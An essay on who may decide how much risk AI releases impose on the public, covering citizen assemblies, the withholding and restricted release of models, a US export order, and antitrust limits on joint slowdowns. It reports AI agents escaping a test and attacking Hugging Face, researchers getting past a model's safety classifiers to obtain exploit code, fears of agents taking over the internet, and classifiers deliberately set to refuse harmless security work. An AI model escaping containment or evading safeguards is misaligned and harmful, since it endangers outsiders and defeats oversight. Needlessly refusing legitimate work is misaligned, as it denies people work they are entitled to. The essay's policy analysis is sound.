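In 2017 the American telecommunications regulator asked for comments on its rules for internet providers and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of them, and one college student sent 7.7 million for the other side. Language models now make it cheap to write a million comments that all look different.

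Agencies are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count comments, which limits the harm a flood of comments can do. But officials still have to find the arguments, and they may use AI to do it. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* warns that an automated summary of thousands of comments determines which points reach officials. It recommends that officials be able to trace each point in a summary to the original comments, and that summaries preserve disagreement. A company with a stake in the rule would also have a clear conflict of interest if its model wrote the summaries.

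An assembly has fewer members to deceive, but more depends on the organisers. If they offered a choice of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, Company A's limit would look moderate. Developers also hold much of the evidence about what their models can do and how useful they are. Choosing witnesses jointly with critics of the industry would help, as would letting members propose their own limits.

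### People who would still have no vote

Each of the three procedures works within one country, so a US assembly would leave out about 96% of the people at risk. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* reports that when the UN Security Council discussed the dangers of AI in September 2026, no one from civil society or the Global South spoke except representatives of member states.

A world assembly is possible in principle. In 2021 organisers chose 100 people by lottery from around the world to discuss climate change before that year's UN summit. An AI assembly chosen the same way would have about 4 Americans, 18 Indians and 17 Chinese. But the 2021 assembly had no power over the governments at the summit, and an AI assembly would have none over the country where most frontier developers are based. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes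 a permanent link between local deliberations and global meetings on AI, so that governments would hear from such groups regularly. This would give people abroad a voice but no way to stop a release.

### Consulting after the decision

Companies can use consultation to make a decision they have already made look legitimate. A developer could run an assembly on a model it has finished training, with customers waiting, and publicise the result only if it was favourable. Upreti and an Indian member of parliament argue in *Society bears AI risks. It must have a say in AI governance* that participation may work only when it is built into institutions.

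Governments also set aside proposals they have asked the public to make. Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French citizens' convention on climate "without filter". When its 150 members delivered 149 proposals in 2020, he immediately rejected three, and the government later weakened others. The members rated the government's response poorly. Still, because the convention had published its proposals before the government could edit them, anyone could compare them with the law that followed.

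The same protection would work for a risk level. The organiser would state in advance what it will do with the result, publish the number as soon as the members vote, and name the person who must answer for any departure from it. Company A could bind itself this way, but if its assembly chose 1 in 100,000, A would have to become a hundred times stricter while Company C carried on as before. A legislature could apply the same result to all three companies.

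## Does a company that withholds or restricts a model face the same objection?

Company A could adopt an assembly's stricter limit without anyone's permission, though it would be at a disadvantage if its rivals carried on. A developer can withhold a model, or some of its abilities, whenever it likes, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026. Nobody elected their executives to make that choice either. Critics who say it is wrong for a company to release a dangerous model without a public mandate must, to be consistent, say whether it is also wrong to withhold one without a mandate.

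### What the companies held back

OpenAI set the precedent for withholding a model in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which wrote fairly convincing text, but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. InfoQ (2026) reports that when Anthropic withheld a model in April 2026, Reddit users brought up GPT-2 while arguing over whether the new warnings were marketing.

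Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It charged for use but offered up to $100 million in free credits, and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source software security. It later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

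OpenAI released its Astra model in September but kept the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In August, OpenAI had expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

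### Why keeping a model back looks different

Suppose Company B has built the model from the earlier example, which carries ten times the risk B allows, and withholds it. A farmer in Kenya is no worse off than before B trained it. If Company A had built the same model, A would have released it, and she would now bear a risk she never agreed to. Under Hansson's right not to be put at risk by others, she would have a complaint against A but not against B.

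B can also change its mind. If better tests lower the estimate, it can release the model next month, and the public will have lost a month's use. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, because people keep their copies. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but that doesn't undo what people have already done with it. Anthropic switched off two such models in June 2026, three days after releasing them, and anyone who had used them to find a software flaw would still know about the flaw.

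Owners also don't usually need a reason to refuse a sale. The US Supreme Court said in 1919 that a company may choose its customers as long as it isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly. Few people would say a chemical firm needs authorisation to refuse a suspicious order for poison.

These arguments work well for a model that sits unused. But the companies don't leave their withheld models unused.

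### Withheld from customers but running in the laboratory

About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents were running an internal research model, and about 5% were running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had named publicly, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The research model harmed outsiders even though OpenAI hadn't put it on sale.

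People outside the company are therefore safe from a withheld model only if its developer also controls what the model can reach. OpenAI says that right after the incident it paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. This pause did more to protect outsiders than keeping the model off the market had. OpenAI says it restored some of the work fairly quickly and reviewed the rest piece by piece, at "great cost" and with delays to its research.

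Elon Musk has suggested that research is unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would stop customers from misusing the abilities, but it would do nothing about laboratory accidents, and outsiders would know less and less about what the companies could do. The objection to a company choosing how much risk strangers bear would still apply in full, because the company would be making the same choice in private.

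### Choosing who gets the defences

A restricted release raises a further problem because the company decides who gets protection. An organisation on Anthropic's list could search its own systems for flaws before criminals had a comparable tool, but a hospital in Peru could not. All eleven named launch partners are American.

When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including the hospital. But attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, so organisations that update slowly may be in more danger after the repair than before it. Restricted release therefore changes the risk for people without access to the model, though it probably helps far more people than it harms.

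In June, Anthropic created a similar divide by releasing one model in two forms. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, including some ordinary security work. An engineer at a small firm who asks Fable to look for flaws in her own code may get a refusal, while a partner with Mythos gets an answer. Anthropic accepted such refusals so that it could sell the model's other abilities widely. The engineer had no say in that trade-off, though it may well be the right one.

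Delay can also lead to more deaths. In the earlier medical research example, waiting was expected to lead to a hundred times as many deaths as it prevented. If Company B withholds such a model, someone who counts every death the same will think B has made a terrible mistake. Someone who thinks it is worse to endanger people than to fail to help them will require much larger benefits before blaming B, though perhaps not a hundred times larger. The estimate of lives saved also comes from a company that would profit from the release, so if B withholds the model despite that estimate, it is at least not favouring its own interests.

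A company that restricts a model may face the same objection if the restriction is profitable. Companies with defensive products to sell can earn a great deal from a tool that most of their rivals' customers can't get. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter post by aicentral, relays an analysis from the economics site ProMarket, which argued that Project Glasswing might break American competition law and that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access. The evidence on motive is mixed. Anthropic gave away much of the early access and gave up general sales of its best model, which seems unlikely to maximise revenue, but the publicity and partnerships were also valuable.

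Sam Altman made a broader version of this complaint when he objected to a single laboratory controlling access to the technology, in the same interview in which he said the world should accept some bad things. Maheshwari and Nyholm's idea of domination helps explain why this matters. If one company holds the only good defence against cyberattacks, everyone else depends on its goodwill, even if the company is generous today.

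But Altman's company had limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a group of its choosing about a month before. He could answer that he objects to one laboratory controlling all access, and that people refused by OpenAI can try Anthropic or Google. That answer is good for most uses of AI but poor for the most dangerous abilities, because criminals can also try the next company. Having several laboratories reduces each one's power over the public, but makes it less likely that any of them can keep a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it. Wide access also suits OpenAI's business.

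Law sometimes limits an owner's right to refuse customers when people can't do without the product. American telephone companies, for example, have to serve everyone on reasonable terms. A legislature could similarly require the developer of a uniquely good defensive model to publish its criteria for access and let rejected applicants appeal. Anthropic's Glasswing announcement describes no appeal. Being denied a tool is still a smaller wrong than being put in danger of death, so the objection to restricted release is weaker than the one to dangerous release. The objection to restricted release gets stronger the further ahead the company is, since fewer others can supply what it refuses.

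### An order from Washington

The US government also restricted two models in 2026, against their developer's wishes. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later it received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

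The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner, had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was minor, because Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws and that all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government let a set of American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, DW, 2026) adds that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

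Nearly all of this is Anthropic's account of an order against its own product, and the government may have had reasons it didn't share. Still, the episode shows that a public body can also restrict a model badly. The order came from an elected government, which has a kind of authority that Anthropic lacks. But the government gave the company no hearing and no reasons it could answer, and it announced no standard that other developers could follow. Foreign partners, some of whom may have been using the model to defend their systems, had to wait longer than American ones.

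Anthropic complied and said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that a narrow way around the safeguards shouldn't be enough to recall a model, because every model on the market has similar weaknesses. If that is true, the order did little for anyone's safety. But the argument again relies on a comparison with rivals, which means Anthropic wanted the government to judge its model by the level of risk the industry had already reached.

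### Five developers and one mistake

A single company can release a dangerous ability to the world, but it usually can't keep the world from getting it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg examined this asymmetry in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally made an airborne form of HIV, and each must decide whether to publish. Each scientist judges the benefits and dangers with some error. If any one of them can publish alone, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group. The discovery may then be published even though most of the group rightly thinks it shouldn't be, and even if nobody is selfish or careless.

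Suppose five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe enough. The chance that all five get it right is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. The chance that at least one releases is therefore

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

If one developer never made this mistake, the figure would fall only to 34%, because the other four could still make it. The ability stays off the market only if all five withhold it.

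The 41% depends on several assumptions, and some of them are clearly wrong for the real industry.

| Situation | Chance that a dangerous model comes out |
|---|---|
| Five developers, each with an independent 10% chance of error | 41% |
| Ten such developers | 65% |
| Five developers, with half of each one's 10% coming from a mistake they all share | 28% |
| Five developers that always make the same mistake together | 10% |
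| Four careful developers at 5% and one careless one at 50% | 59% |
| Five developers at 10% that obey a majority vote | 0.9% |

Developers' errors are not fully independent. They read the same research, use some of the same tests and hire from one another, so a test that misses a danger at one company may miss it at the others. This overlap lowers the chance that at least one of them errs, but when they err, all five release together. Competition can also raise each company's own chance of error, because executives who expect a rival to release soon have a reason to conclude that their own model is safe.

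The developers aren't equally careful either. In the row with one careless company, halving each careful company's chance of error would lower the total only from 59% to 55%, while halving the careless company's would lower it to 39%. A rule that binds the least careful developer would therefore reduce risk much more than extra care from the others, which is a strong practical reason for a rule that applies to all of them.

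The calculation also assumes that a single release does all the harm. This is roughly right for published weights or a recipe for a pathogen. Other harms grow with the number of people using a dangerous model, as Williams and colleagues point out, so each company that holds back reduces the damage even if others release. Withholding is also more useful when no rival is close. If Anthropic was really months ahead with Mythos, its decision alone determined whether criminals got the ability during those months. Holding back therefore works best when one company has a great deal of power over everyone else, so supporters of restraint will often be relying on the same power that critics object to.

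Wrongly withholding a model is much less likely to matter. Suppose instead that the model is safe and useful, and each of the five developers has a 10% chance of withholding it. The public loses it only if all five do, and the chance of that is 1 in 100,000. A market of independent developers is therefore very good at delivering useful models and rather bad at stopping dangerous ones. This weakens the complaint that a cautious company deprives the public of benefits, at least where rivals can offer the same ones.

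Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in such situations give weight to one another's judgement rather than act on their own estimate alone. They could do that by voting. If the five developers agreed to obey a majority, they would decide wrongly only if at least three of them were wrong at once, and the chance of that is just under 1%. Requiring unanimous consent would be a mistake, because any one of the five could then block a good model, and the chance of wrongly withholding it would be the same 41%.

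This argument doesn't settle who should vote. Five chief executives would share a conflict of interest, so they would tend to err in the same direction, and their majority would be much less reliable than the calculation suggests. A regulator or a panel outside the industry could also make the common decision. But the arithmetic is still a reason not to let each company decide alone, even for people who don't care about mandates.

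### Slowing down together

Developers began calling for a joint slowdown in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary. In the same weeks, Altman said that "we may have to pace" development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

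On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out a plan to slow AI progress. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do enormous damage. He worried that such a group might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He hoped that slowing down would give researchers an extra year or two to make models safe before they became critically capable.

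His first step was to let outside evaluators work inside each company, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. The second was for frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". The third was an agreement with authoritarian states. He argued that slowing down would also give the public time to deliberate, since society "must have a say". Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support the same day.

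Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a race for profit makes the danger worse but asks who should set the pace. Karpf points out that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed limiting the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell its shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would mostly protect established companies from newcomers. Amodei's essay gives these critics some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so the companies that were ahead would expect to stay ahead.

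The critics' suspicion doesn't show that slowing down would be wrong. Someone can profit from a good idea, and Amodei also asked for regulation that would bind companies unwilling to cooperate. But a joint slowdown needs more authority than a lone one. When Company B withholds a model, its customers can go elsewhere. If every leading developer agrees to hold back, they can't, and five companies have decided for the whole world how long to wait for new medicines and how much safety the wait should provide. Even if they decided well, they would be choosing the trade-off between risk and benefit for people who had no part in the choice, which is also the objection to their decisions about release.

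### What antitrust law allows

American law already treats the two cases differently. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Courts condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the reasons behind them, such as agreements to limit output, which a pact to stop developing new models closely resembles.

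A company that pauses by itself has made no agreement, so it runs little risk under this law. It also achieves little, as the calculation above suggests and as Anthropic has said of its own position. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett designed a scheme that would achieve more. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause, tell the others, and the others would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions:

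- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, the legal risk is low.
- If the companies sign a contract to pause, a court might condemn it automatically.
- If each company signs separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's product.

The features that make a pause effective also make it easier to attack in court. Companies will trust one another to pause only if they have clear commitments, ways of checking compliance and penalties for cheating, and a plaintiff would use each of these as evidence of an agreement.

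The companies can't count on safety as an antitrust defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, holding that the Sherman Act doesn't let an industry argue that competition itself is too risky. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out. A company that lost could have to pay triple damages.

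Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors for good reason. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust fumes more thoroughly than the law required. Their engineers had met to discuss technical standards, and the public got dirtier air as a result. AI developers who met to set a safety standard could likewise agree on a low one.

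Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that six days after Amodei's essay, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceX over the slowdown. They allege that the executives' public replies to the essay formed part of an illegal agreement. *دعوى قضائية*, in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, reports that the plaintiffs trace the plan back to the July statement and claim that paying subscribers will get less for their money. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed with each other and didn't merely praise the same idea in public. The case illustrates a gap in the law, because subscribers can sue over a slowdown that might make their chatbot worse, while people who might die without a slowdown have no similar claim.

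The companies have asked for exemptions. Townhall's opinion article *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) describes Amodei's request as one for "narrow" exemptions, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad one, which the administration dismissed as an attempt to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". The breadth of the exemption matters because a company that may only tell its rivals about a dangerous test result has much less opportunity to collude than one that may discuss release dates and prices with them.

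Existing law gives pacing agreements little protection. Holland & Knight explains that an act protecting joint research would cover them only in part. The federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and aicentral reports that they had asked for comments but not issued replacements by the time of its post. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep "cracking down on unlawful collaborations" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

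Felstead thinks the cleanest answer is a statute that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a set threshold. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The statute would also remove much of the problem of authority, because a legislature would have chosen the threshold and voters could punish it for choosing badly. An antitrust exemption without a threshold would remove only the legal obstacle. Companies would still decide how much risk the public bears, but they could do so together instead of separately.

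### The president and the slowdown

President Trump opposed the idea from the start. Two days after Amodei's essay, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also dismissed calls for new rules, saying the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

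He has also described threatening an AI executive, though not over a slowdown. In a *60 Minutes* interview in November, he said officials had told someone at "one of the big" companies to get ready for jail because of a report that the person was "doing something bad with AI". By his account, reported in Business Standard's *Trump says he threatened AI executive with arrest over security concerns*, the executive then "totally changed everything". Trump named neither the person nor the offence, and IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* notes that nobody has corroborated the story. If it's true, officials used government power without a public process, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that a company would be punished for holding a model back.

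A company that slows down alone isn't defying the voters who elected Trump. He has said he wants American companies to stay ahead, but no law obliges any of them to release a model. A joint pact that the elected government had refused to authorise would be harder to defend, since the companies couldn't claim that anyone had approved it on the public's behalf. In the November interview, Trump said he was "absolutely" open to working with Democrats on AI safety, provided the United States kept its lead. A law ordering a pause would need his signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.
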